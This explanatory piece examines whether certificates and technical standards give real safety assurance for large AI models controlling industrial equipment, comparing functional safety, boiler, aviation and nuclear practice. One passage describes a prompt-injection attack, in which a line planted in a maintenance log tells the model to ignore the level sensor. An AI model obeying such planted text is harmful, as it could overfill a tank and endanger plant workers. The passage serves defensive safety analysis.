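# Technical standards for large AI models as a safety assurance tool in critical industry

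## What standards, conformity and assurance mean

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements, methods or guidance for repeated use. Industry has used standards for more than a century, for products such as boilers, wiring and screw threads. Standards bodies are now writing them for large AI models, which are neural networks trained on broad data that people can use for many tasks. The best known are large language models (LLMs), which take in and produce text. Operators of factories, power grids, water works and process plants are starting to use large AI models in and around operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes.

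Buyers and regulators in these industries often ask whether equipment meets the relevant standard, and are somewhat reassured if it does. That reassurance may not be as justified when the equipment contains a large model. It takes several steps to get from "it meets the standard" to "it is safe enough to use at this plant", and each can fail on its own.

Suppose a storage tank has an inlet valve, a level sensor and an electronic controller that opens and closes the valve. The plant has added a chat interface, in which an LLM turns what the operator types into an instruction for the controller. The operator types "Open inlet valve for filling". This is routine when the tank is half full, but when it is nearly full, opening the valve can make it overflow. An overflow is a nuisance if the tank holds clean water, but it could start a fire if the tank holds solvent. The operator's command doesn't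 include the liquid level, so the model may well produce the same output whether the tank is half full or nearly full.

### Four kinds of standard

*The ABC's of Standards Activities* (Breitenberg, 2009), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the Baltimore fire of 1904. Fire companies came from as far away as New York, but many were useless because their hose couplings did not fit the city's hydrants. A coupling with the right thread fits, so meeting the standard achieves nearly everything that anyone wants from it. Safety is harder to standardize because no gauge measures it directly. Writers of a safety standard list requirements that they believe lead to safety, but a product can meet all of them and still be unsafe.

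How wide the gap is depends partly on what the standard governs. Four kinds matter for industrial AI.

A management system standard governs an organisation. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, 2025) gives ISO/IEC 42001 as an example for AI, from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies for industry. A firm that follows it must set up roles, risk processes and a cycle of continuous improvement. A development process standard governs how engineers build something. It might require a hazard analysis before design starts, or a record of where the training data came from. A product performance standard governs what the finished product does, for instance that no "open" command leaves the chat interface while the tank is more than 90 per cent full. A test method standard governs how a laboratory measures that performance, including how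 many trials to run, how to word the requests and which liquid levels to test, but it need not set a pass mark.

These kinds overlap in practice. Breitenberg points out that a product standard may contain its own test method. But a vendor could fully meet a management system standard and still sell a chat interface that overfills tanks, whereas the 90 per cent rule, if the interface obeys it, applies directly to the tank.

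Breitenberg also distinguishes performance standards from design standards. A performance standard for a water pipe sets the pressure that the pipe must withstand, whereas a design standard requires copper of a given gauge and diameter. The design standard is easier to check, and it works because engineers know how gauge and diameter determine strength. Engineers have no comparable knowledge of LLMs. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, observe that for many AI systems nobody can give a mechanistic explanation that engineers would accept as proof of safety. A product standard for an LLM therefore has to rely on performance requirements, which Breitenberg describes as harder to write and often harder to verify.

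Standards also differ in how binding they are. In European drafting, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a document that uses only "should" contains no requirements for an auditor to check. Most standards are voluntary until a regulator or a large customer requires them. Following a harmonised standard, one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, creates a legal presumption of conformity with the EU legal duties it covers.

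### Certificates and what they cover

Conformity assessment means finding out whether something meets a standard. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), another NIST primer, describes it in stages. A laboratory tests samples, an inspector examines an installation, or an auditor goes through records. Somebody then reviews this evidence and issues a statement that the object meets the requirements. The statement is called a supplier's declaration if the maker issues it and a certification if an independent third party does. Some schemes add surveillance, which means repeating some of the checks later to keep the statement valid.

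An accreditation body assesses a certifier or laboratory and attests that it is competent to do its work. ISO does not certify anyone, and certifiers can choose whether to seek accreditation, as ISO explains in *How to become a certification body*. Accreditation is limited for AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that some certifications of competence in AI assurance exist, but that no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issues them.

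A certificate is evidence only that what the certifier checked meets the requirements the certifier used. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers only the cord cannot give a buyer confidence in the pot's electrical safety, however carefully the laboratory tests the cord, because the standard does not cover the heating element. They also note that inspection generally shows conformity only for the items inspected or the lot sampled.

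The distance is greater still for management systems. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, by ISO and the international association of accreditation bodies (IAF), explains this for the best-known quality management standard. ISO 9001 sets requirements for an organisation's management system, not for its products. Certification should give customers confidence that the firm can consistently supply what they asked for, but it does not mean that anyone has certified the product or that every unit will conform.

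Suppose the vendor of the chat interface holds an accredited certificate to ISO/IEC 42001. The accreditation body has vouched for the certifier, and the certifier has vouched for the vendor's management system. The certificate has some value to the plant, because a well-run vendor probably builds better products than a chaotic one, but nobody in this chain has examined the tank.

### Safety, security, compliance and assurance

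In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK jointly issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. In the guidance, "safety" refers to physical safety, because operational technology (OT) systems control things that can hurt people or damage property. "Security" refers to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems.

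A stuck level sensor that makes a tank overflow is a safety problem, though nobody intended harm. An intruder who reads the plant's recipes causes a security problem but no physical danger. An intruder who falsifies the level reading causes both kinds of problem. Good security practice can also conflict with safety, as when a login screen times out and delays an operator who needs to close a valve quickly.

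AI developers often use "safety" in another sense. According to ITU, current industry testing often looks for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and does not verify that a system is safe or reliable. A model that refuses every request about explosives could still cause an accident by opening the valve on a full tank.

The agencies equate safety with functional safety. Engineers commonly use "functional safety" more narrowly, to mean the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system acting correctly. For example, a device that shuts a valve when the level in a tank is high contributes to functional safety, while a tank wall thick enough not to burst contributes only to safety in general. The narrower sense is the useful one for a model that takes part in control.

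Compliance also differs from assurance. Compliance means meeting the requirements of a standard, contract or law. Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system has some property, such as safety. The UK government describes AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. Compliance can be part of the evidence, but even full compliance gives very little assurance if the requirements miss the main hazard. Other evidence includes test results, operating history and engineering analysis, and engineers sometimes assemble all of it into a structured argument known as a safety case.

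### Where models sit in a plant

Engineers commonly describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which divides it into levels from the physical equipment at the bottom to the office at the top. CISA and ASD's ACSC use the model to sort established and potential uses of AI.

| Purdue level | What is there | AI uses that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of data for training models, mostly predictive ones |
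| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers and similar devices | Small pre-trained predictive models for spotting anomalies, balancing loads or holding a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control systems and operator screens for one process or line | Predictive models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and stores of past readings | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
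| 4 and 5: business networks | Ordinary corporate IT | LLMs and AI agents for workflow; analysis of OT data together with IT data |

Predictive models, which learn from past readings to forecast a number or flag an anomaly, typically appear at levels 0 to 3. LLMs typically appear at levels 4 and 5, perhaps using data the plant has exported from its OT network. The tank's chat interface is an exception. Its LLM may run on a server in the business network or in a vendor's cloud, but its output goes to a level 1 controller and moves a level 0 valve. That destination matters more for judging the danger than where the LLM runs.

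It also matters what people do with the output. At the tank the same LLM could have any of three roles.

In an advisory role, the model produces a recommendation ("level is 48 per cent, filling is fine") and the operator decides. An error does harm only if the operator accepts it, but this protection weakens over time. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose manual skills and situational awareness. If an operator approves every suggestion without checking it, the model is in effect controlling the process.

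A model can also write control code, such as the logic that opens the valve below 60 per cent and closes it at 90. Engineers can then read, test and freeze the code, and the model does not need to be running when the valve moves. But a mistake they miss becomes a systematic fault, which recurs whenever the same conditions do, and it may go unnoticed for months until those conditions arise. The agencies expect vendors to offer more devices with AI functions for engineering and modifying control.

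Finally, a model can issue commands while the plant is running. Each request is then another chance for error, and there may be no time for anyone to step in. The agencies urge caution because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and they recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. The chat interface has this role if its instruction goes straight to the controller. If an operator must confirm the instruction first, the role is somewhere between advice and command, depending on how carefully the operator reads the confirmation.

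### From "it meets the standard" to "it is safe enough"

Suppose a vendor shows the plant a certificate that the chat interface meets a standard, this time one for the product itself. The plant manager concludes that the interface is safe and secure enough to use on the tank. The certificate alone supports that conclusion only if five premises are true.

1. Meeting the requirements lowers the risk by a known or bounded amount. An exact figure is unnecessary; "at least tenfold" would do. If this premise fails, the standard may still be sensible practice and a fair reason to prefer one vendor over another. But a manager who can tolerate one overflow in a thousand years, and who starts from one in ten, has no way of telling whether the certificate closes any of that distance.

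2. People can specify the hazards and the required behaviour in advance. "Never open the valve above 90 per cent" is easy to write down. It does not cover the day when the tank is empty because a cleaner is inside it. If the premise fails, a product can satisfy every clause and cause harm in a way that no clause mentions. The writers also have to think well ahead, since a standard often takes 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication, by ITU's account. And they may have had other settings in mind: CISA and ASD’s ACSC note that current international AI standards broadly suit IT environments and not OT.

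3. Checks before use can show that the system meets the requirements. Here the requirement may be exactly right and the certificate still unfounded. Bisconti and Galisai point out that the same model with the same input can produce different outputs from one run to the next, and that benchmarks often reward surface pattern matching over robust generalisation. One correct refusal at 95 per cent full is therefore weak evidence about the next request, or about the same request in other words. If the premise fails, the plant has a good rule and no good grounds for thinking that the interface follows it.

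4. An attacker cannot undo what the checks showed. The agencies list prompt injection among the security risks specific to AI. In such an attack someone plants text in material that the model will read, and the model treats the text as an instruction. At the tank it could be a line in a maintenance log stating that the level sensor is faulty and that the model should ignore it. If the premise fails, the test results describe the interface on days when nobody is trying to misuse it. They could be perfectly accurate for those days.

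5. The system that runs is the system that the assessors checked. Vendors update models often, plants change their processes, and an integrator may connect the interface to a different controller. A model's accuracy can also drift as incoming data departs from what it saw in training. The UK government calls certification "a static process". If the premise fails, the evidence may be excellent, but it belongs to last year's system, and somebody has to show that the differences do not matter.

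The first premise is about how the requirements relate to risk. The others are about whether the requirements cover the hazards and whether the running system meets them. If any one of these premises is false, the manager cannot conclude from the certificate alone that the plant is safe. That does not mean the plant is unsafe, because the manager may have other evidence or other protection.

How much the premises matter also depends on the model's role. If the LLM only advises, and a separate float switch shuts the valve at high level whatever the model outputs, the chance of an overflow depends mostly on the switch. If the LLM can open the valve and there is no other safeguard, all five premises have to hold at the same time. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise against using LLMs for safety decisions in OT at all, citing unreliability and fabricated output.

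## How functional safety standards set and meet a risk target

The first premise, that meeting the requirements lowers the risk by a known amount, is most likely to hold in functional safety. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions. A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there, such as closing a valve when the liquid level is too high. Engineers who follow the standard start from the accident they want to prevent and work out how reliable the safety function has to be. Lundteigen (2026) explains the method in *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

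Before the 1980s, safety logic ran on simple electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted they were fit for safety work, because software was harder to inspect and easy to change, and its faults could go unnoticed for a long time. IEC published the first version of IEC 61508 in 1998, after years of work on how to use such controllers safely. Its main users are equipment makers. Plant owners and engineering firms in the process industry use IEC 61511, which builds on IEC 61508 and covers how to assemble certified equipment into a protection system and run that system.

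### From a hazard to a required probability

The work begins with a hazard analysis of the equipment without its safety systems. A common method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a workshop in which people who know the plant's design, operation and maintenance go through it section by section. They combine process parameters with guide words. Combining "level" with "more", for example, prompts them to consider the tank overflowing. For each deviation they record causes, consequences and existing protection. If the tank holds solvent, an overflow could start a fire. Causes of the overflow include a stuck level sensor and an "open" command that arrives when the tank is nearly full. The second premise, that people can specify the hazards in advance, depends heavily on how good this workshop is.

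The owner then sets a tolerable frequency for the accident. This is an uncomfortable judgement, because any figure above zero means accepting some harm. Lundteigen reports that the offshore oil and gas industry often tolerates the loss of a main safety function, such as the control room or the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years. For a single event that could cause such a loss, the limit is typically ten times stricter. In the tank example, the owner sets the limit at 5 overflows in 100,000 years, or 0.00005 a year.

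The next step is to estimate how often the tank would overflow without a dedicated safety function. Say that a wrong "open" command arrives once a year and that the ordinary controller stops the filling in time on nine occasions out of ten. That leaves 0.1 occasions a year, which engineers call demands, on the high-level trip, a separate float switch that shuts the inlet valve. The tank overflows if the trip fails on one of them:

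overflow frequency = demand rate × PFD

PFD is the probability of failure on demand, the average chance that the trip fails when the plant needs it. With 0.1 demands a year and a tolerable frequency of 0.00005 a year, the PFD must be at most 0.0005, or one failure in 2,000 demands. These numbers are illustrative, but real calculations have the same form.

A designer can split the required risk reduction between several protections. In Lundteigen's example, a required reduction by a factor of 2,000 is split between an electronic safety function with a PFD of 0.01 and a different kind of protection that fails at most one time in twenty. At the tank, the second protection might be an overflow pipe to a spare vessel. The designer can multiply the two probabilities only if no single fault can disable both protections.

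Engineers often do this allocation with a worksheet method called layers of protection analysis (LOPA). They can credit the ordinary control system with at most a tenfold risk reduction, and with none if the problem started in the control system itself. If the chat interface counts as part of that system, the factor of ten disappears and the trip has to handle one demand a year. Its PFD then has to be 0.00005, which is ten times stricter than it would otherwise be, even though the LLM has no part in the trip.

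### The four safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 groups the required probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It uses the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for a function that the plant needs up to about once a year, and the frequency of dangerous failures per hour for one that acts more often or continuously as part of normal operation.

| SIL | Low demand: PFD | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
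|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A PFD of 0.0005 is in the SIL 3 band, but so is a PFD of 0.0009. A trip with that higher PFD would let the tank overflow 9 times in 100,000 years, nearly twice what the owner tolerates, so the owner should specify the PFD as well as the SIL. The stricter figure of 0.00005 falls in SIL 4. Some industries rule out SIL 4 because they think building and operating anything that reliable is unrealistic, though railway signalling uses it.

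The right-hand column applies if the tank has no trip and relies on its controller alone, so a dangerous controller failure leads directly to an overflow. Dividing 0.00005 a year by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 6 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour, which again falls within SIL 4. An LLM that operated the valve with no other safeguard would have to meet that figure.

A SIL applies to a complete safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve. A controller sold with a SIL 3 certificate is suitable for use in a SIL 3 function, but the function can still fall short of SIL 3 if the valve is too unreliable.

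### Designing, checking and running the trip

Engineers next write a safety requirements specification. It states what the trip must do, at what level and how fast, and what should happen if it loses power. Then they choose hardware and calculate whether it meets the target. For a single chain of devices, a common approximation is

PFD ≈ λT / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until someone tests the trip, and T is the time between tests. The factor of one half is there because a failure happens, on average, midway between two tests. If the trip suffers one hidden failure in 100 years and the plant tests it yearly, the PFD is 0.005, ten times too high. Testing it about every five weeks brings the figure down to 0.0005. A second sensor and a second valve could achieve the same with fewer tests.

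IEC 61508 also sets a minimum number of hardware faults that each part of the function must tolerate, regardless of the result of the reliability calculation. Under one of the standard's two routes for setting this minimum, every part of a SIL 3 function must still work after one dangerous fault. Lundteigen describes the requirement as a limit on how far designers can rely on the calculation, since optimistic failure rates would otherwise justify too simple a design.

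IEC 61511 requires a functional safety assessment before start-up, and an outside company often carries it out. The assessors interview staff and spot-check the main documents, including the hazard analysis and the specification. Lundteigen estimates that this usually takes a few days of preparation and a day or two on site. The assessment can be this short, even for a system meant to fail only once in 2,000 demands, because the assessors review other people's evidence rather than produce their own.

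Once the trip is in service, staff record its failures and periodically use them to recalculate the PFD. If the result is worse than the target, they test more often or replace the equipment. Changes go through a separate review, and even a new setpoint can require engineers to revisit the hazard analysis. The standards use these steps to address the fifth premise, that the running system is the one the assessors checked.

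### Failures that the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation covers random hardware failures. Springs break and contacts corrode at unpredictable moments, but across many similar parts the failure rate is fairly steady, and engineers can estimate it from records. Systematic failures come from faults in the specification, design or software. If a programmer enters a trip level of 99 per cent instead of 90, the trip acts too late every time, and adding a second controller that runs the same program does not help.

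Software does not wear out, so it has no λ to look up. With a fixed program, the same input and internal state either trigger a fault or do not. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, explains why one can speak of a probability anyway: nobody knows exactly which inputs trigger failures or which inputs the plant will produce. In a simplified form,

PFD = Σ P(x) F(x)

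where P(x) is the probability that a demand is of type x, and F(x) is 1 if the software fails dangerously on it and 0 if it does not. Imagine that the trip's software misses an unusually fast rise in level, and that one demand in 200 is like that. This fault alone contributes 0.005, ten times the whole allowance for the tank. But engineers who knew about it would correct it, and engineers who do not know about it have nothing to put into the sum. Testing can estimate the total, though at SIL 3 it takes thousands of representative demands.

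IEC 61508 therefore has developers follow prescribed techniques instead of a calculation. According to Lundteigen, the aim is to keep the effect of systematic faults negligible relative to the SIL requirement. In practice, the trip's PFD of 0.0005 is calculated for the hardware alone, on the assumption that the software adds almost nothing to it.

The standard lists the techniques in tables and grades them by SIL. A technique can be mandatory, highly recommended, recommended, not recommended, or have no recommendation for or against it. Developers who leave out a highly recommended technique must explain why. A strongly typed programming language, in which the compiler rejects many mix-ups between kinds of data, is highly recommended at every level. Automated checking of error-prone parts of the language is highly recommended only at SIL 3 and 4. Some tables also grade how thoroughly developers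 must apply a technique, from low to high.

Manufacturers turn these tables into working rules. The safety manual for one ABB controller forbids loops in safety programs written in one language and allows another language only up to SIL 2. The engineering software will not load a program into the controller if it breaks certain rules.

### What connects the techniques to fewer failures

Much of this is plausible engineering. A program without loops cannot get stuck in an infinite loop, and a reviewer who compares the code with the specification has some chance of noticing the 99. The standard also links techniques to desirable properties of the software, such as completeness. According to the definition quoted in Analog Devices' *desirable properties of software*, a software specification is complete if it covers every safety need that earlier phases allocated to the software. It is reasonable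 to expect software with such properties to fail less often.

Each step up in SIL cuts the permitted PFD tenfold, but the techniques change far less. The table on programming languages and tools that Lundteigen reproduces has five rows, and four of them are identical from SIL 1 to SIL 4, while the permitted PFD falls by a factor of 1,000. In her table for system design, the five core measures are the same for SIL 1 and SIL 2, including the required thoroughness. Other tables may differ more between levels, but it is hard to see how anyone could derive a tenfold reduction in PFD from these.

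A technique could also remove many faults and leave the software almost as dangerous as before, because some faults rarely cause failures. Zhao cites a classic study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. In Zhao's illustration, removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. How much the prescribed techniques reduce failures depends on which faults they catch, and the tables contain no data on that.

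Operating experience could in principle provide the missing evidence, but it accumulates very slowly at a single plant. With one demand every ten years, the tank's trip would be needed about three times in a thirty-year life. Three successes are consistent with a PFD of either 0.0005 or 0.1.

So even here, the first premise holds better for hardware than for software. For hardware, the standard gives a risk reduction that engineers can calculate and then check against their records. For software, a SIL is closer to a measure of how much care the developers took, and Lundteigen describes SIL partly as a way to differentiate the level of effort. That care probably reduces dangerous failures, but the tables do not establish by how much.

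### Artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

The edition in force dates from 2010, well before LLMs. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chipmaker, the standard's software part marks artificial intelligence as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Lundteigen goes further and writes that this edition does not permit AI. But she also explains that "not recommended" means the standard strongly discourages a technique and calls for a justification from anyone who uses it. For a SIL 3 trip, the difference between this and a ban may not matter much, because the justification would have to convince an assessor. The blog post also quotes a more favorable passage from Part 7 of the standard, which says that AI-based systems may support supervisory actions efficiently.

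Lundteigen bases her doubts on the properties that the standard calls for in software. The specification of a trained system is implicit in its training data, so developers have no explicit document to check for correctness. Reviewers cannot read its functions as they would ordinary code, or understand them well enough to verify them fully. The system may also behave unexpectedly if its training data were incomplete or its performance declines over time. However, she sees a possible benefit in that a trained system may cope with more situations than its designers first considered. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications.

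Voting on the software part of the third edition of IEC 61508 is due to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and the 61508 Association expects the new edition to be available in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The draft sorts AI into three software technology classes. Roughly, existing safety methods suffice for class I, class II needs extra measures, and for class III nobody knows a sufficient set of measures. An LLM deciding whether to open the valve would most likely be in class III. According to the scope of the draft of Part 1, published on the UK standards body's page (BSI, *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*), the standard applies to class I, and to class II together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the scope only includes a note that a SIL can apply to the hardware on which the software runs.

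The new edition may also affect models that only write control code. IEC's list of changes includes new requirements for off-line support tools, the programs developers use to build safety software. An LLM that drafts the logic of the high-level trip would presumably count as one.

### Why a model's errors are systematic

The computer that runs an LLM can fail at random, for example when a memory chip breaks, and engineers can estimate how often this happens. The model itself is a fixed set of numbers produced by training and, like other software, it does not wear out. If it opens the valve on a nearly full tank, the cause is in how it was trained, what information it had or how someone connected it to the controller. These are matters of specification and design, so the model's own errors are systematic.

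LLM faults are systematic even though many LLMs pick each word by a weighted random draw, because the weights come from training. If a model answers "open" 2 per cent of the time to a certain request that it should refuse, the fault is that 2 per cent probability, which is present every time the request is made. If a developer turns off the random draw, so that the model always picks the most likely word, it will make some mistakes every time and others never.

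If two redundant valves fail independently, each once in 100 demands, they fail together once in 10,000. Two copies of the same LLM were trained on the same data and are likely to fail on the same requests, so nobody can assume that their errors are independent. Models from different vendors may also share much of their training text.

Zhao's formula extends to an LLM if F(x) becomes a probability of failure instead of 0 or 1, but P(x) is harder to determine because operators can phrase the same request in countless ways. Small variations in a prompt can change the output substantially, which *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis et al., 2026) lists among the known weaknesses of LLMs. "Open inlet valve for filling" and "start filling the tank" might therefore need separate terms in the sum.

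When no failure rate is available for ordinary software, the standard prescribes techniques instead. Most of these techniques require something that a person can specify, divide into modules and review. In the trip's program, the rule that the valve shuts at 90 per cent is a line of code that a reviewer can find. An LLM may follow the same rule every time anyone has observed it, but it contains no such line. Using a strongly typed language or banning loops in the surrounding software does not make the LLM's choice between opening the valve and refusing more reliable.

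## What safety standards achieved in other engineering fields

In functional safety, engineers can calculate how much a standard reduces risk from hardware, but not from software. Standards also govern boilers and airliners, which are now safe enough that people propose copying their rules for AI. The case for doing so depends on how much of that safety came from the standards and whether the same methods could work on a large model.

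### Boilers and the ASME code

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote the main US boiler code. ASME's own history, *The True Harnessing of Steam*, reports that 159 boilers exploded in the US in 1880, and more than 2,000 in the society's first decade. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* published an insurer's records in March 1881 that put the 1880 total at 170, with 259 people killed and 555 injured. The country had about 100,000 boilers by 1890, so on average at least one in 500 exploded each year.

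Engineers first tried to make steam boilers safer by adding safety devices, as software safety researcher Nancy Leveson recounts in an essay in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Makers fitted valves that released steam at a dangerous pressure and lead plugs that melted if the boiler overheated. But the number of explosions kept rising. Engineers did not yet understand how pressure built up in boilers or how corrosion affected them, and they had badly misjudged working conditions and the skill of operators.

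In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. An ASME board drafted a short set of rules that the state legislature endorsed, and ASME published its first full code in 1914. Some manufacturers objected to limits on steam pressure, and one boiler engineer accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company.

The heart of the code is a calculation. For a cylindrical shell, the early rule was

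maximum working pressure = (S × t × E) / (R × F)

where S is the tensile strength of the steel, t the thickness of the plate, E the strength of the seam as a fraction of the plate's, R the inside radius and F a factor of safety, originally 5. A half-inch plate of 55,000 psi steel, with a radius of 30 inches and a seam 80 per cent as strong as the plate, may work at about 147 psi. By the same arithmetic it should burst at about 733 psi. ASME later lowered the factor to 4 and then 3.5 as materials and welding improved. The maker also fills the finished boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure, in front of an inspector who works for an insurer or a public authority. More inspections follow in service.

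The first premise, that meeting the requirements lowers the risk by a known or bounded amount, holds well here. Doubling the shell's thickness roughly doubles its bursting pressure. The margin also covers unidentified weaknesses, such as a bad batch of steel, as long as they reduce the shell's strength by less than a factor of five.

Catastrophic explosions of pressure vessels are now extremely rare, according to Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022). The ASME code's share of the improvement is harder to establish, because ASME's history gives no count of explosions after 1914. The National Board, which represents boiler inspectors, reported 2,612 incidents in North America in 1995 and 2,087 in 1996, but an "incident" need not be a catastrophic failure, so these figures are not comparable with the 159 explosions of 1880.

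Boiler explosions may also have declined for reasons other than the code. Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler* puts the rate in the 1850s at almost one explosion every four days, and describes factory owners who assumed that their boilers would explode. The Hartford company began selling insurance combined with inspection in 1866, nearly fifty years before the code. Munich Re presents this as a new idea that put loss prevention first, though it owns the company and has a reason to stress its role. Better steel, welded seams and the replacement of small factory steam engines by electric motors probably helped too. Safety in Engineering describes decades of largely empirical progress, in which designers and operators learned from accidents. The code probably contributed by making those lessons binding on firms that would otherwise have ignored them, but nobody has separated its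 effect from those of the other causes.

### Aircraft software and DO-178C

Aircraft makers normally follow the DO-178C standard to show regulators that airborne software is acceptable. Engineers first work out how the failure of each function would affect the aircraft. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper that contrasts AI governance with aviation practice, gives the target for a critical function such as flight control as no more than 10⁻⁹ failures an hour. As in IEC 61508, nobody calculates such a rate for the software itself. Instead, the severity of the failure sets a software level, which determines the objectives developers must meet.

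| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Number of objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: normally loss of the aircraft | 71 | As for B, plus each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious injuries or a few deaths | 69 | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major: heavy crew workload, possibly injuries | 62 | Every statement |
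| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage of the code's structure |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | Nothing |

The objectives include reviewing the requirements and tracing the code back to them. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must do many of the checks.

The last column describes structural coverage, which measures how much of the program the tests reach. Suppose the tank's high-level trip contains the rule "if the level is above 90 per cent or the sensor has failed, close the valve". One test at 95 per cent reaches the instruction to close. Adding a test at 50 per cent exercises both outcomes of the decision, which is enough for level B. Both tests would pass even if the programmer had connected the sensor-failure signal wrongly. Level A therefore requires a third test, with the level at 50 per cent and a failed sensor, to show that this signal alone can close the valve. Developers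 write tests from the requirements, so code that no test reaches indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or code that no requirement calls for.

Developers of aircraft software keep every version of the software and its documents under configuration control. After a change, they must show again that they meet the objectives it affects. After an accident, investigators independent of the manufacturer and the airline look for causes, and regulators can order changes or ground the fleet.

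Aviation software has a very good safety record. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, a paper on the previous edition of the aviation software standard, Daniels (2014) counted over 22,000 certified jets in service and found no loss of a passenger-carrying aircraft that anyone had attributed to software failure. *Bounding the Black Box* makes a similar claim for the years since.

Both claims depend on what counts as a software failure. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway, touching down on one side first. The software held back some of the braking devices for several seconds, as its requirements specified, because the landing did not meet its definition of being on the ground. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. Daniels cites this case and Peter Ladkin's compendium of incidents. In most of those incidents, the software correctly implemented a requirement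 that was unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. MCAS used one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots lost control.

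Boeing's hazard assessment had classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not simulated the situation the crews faced, in which a bad sensor also set off several other alarms. During development, Boeing had also increased the maximum angle MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

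DO-178C gives little protection against this kind of mistake, because developers receive the hazard classification from the system-level analysis. If that analysis is wrong, they can meet every objective for the assigned level and still deliver a dangerous function that works as specified. The second premise, that people can specify the hazards and the required behaviour in advance, failed in an industry with long experience of doing so. An engineer who assumes that the tank's operator will always notice a wrong "open" command is making much the same assumption as Boeing.

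Aviation was able to correct the failure, though regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide only after the second crash, in March 2019. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept it grounded for 20 months, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once for each event. An industry without independent investigators or the power to ground a product might have gone on blaming the pilots.

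### Nuclear power and diverse protection

Nuclear engineers design plants assuming that any one protection may fail. They call this defence in depth, and the International Atomic Energy Agency describes five levels of it: preventing faults, controlling small deviations, stopping a fault from becoming a severe accident, limiting a severe accident, and protecting people off site. Several physical barriers also separate the fuel from the environment.

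Layers of protection must not share a weakness. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded most of the emergency diesel generators, and three reactors melted down. One air-cooled generator at unit 6 kept running and supplied enough power to save units 5 and 6. Air-cooled generators at two other units also survived, but water had reached the switchgear that connected them. Air cooling helped only where the rest of the equipment also stayed dry.

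Redundant copies of a program can all fail from the same fault. Since 1993 the US nuclear regulator has expected applicants to consider a software fault that disables every channel of a digital protection system at once, and to show that a different kind of backup would still protect the plant. Sizewell B in England has such a backup, a second protection system that does not rely on computers.

Major reactor accidents are too rare to show how much the standards contributed to safety. But defence in depth suits an unpredictable component unusually well, because engineers can argue that the system is safe without knowing how often that component fails. A plant applies the same principle when it puts a mechanical float switch beside its chat interface.

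### Road vehicles and harm without a malfunction

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. No part of the car had broken, and its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software changed its classification of her several times but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

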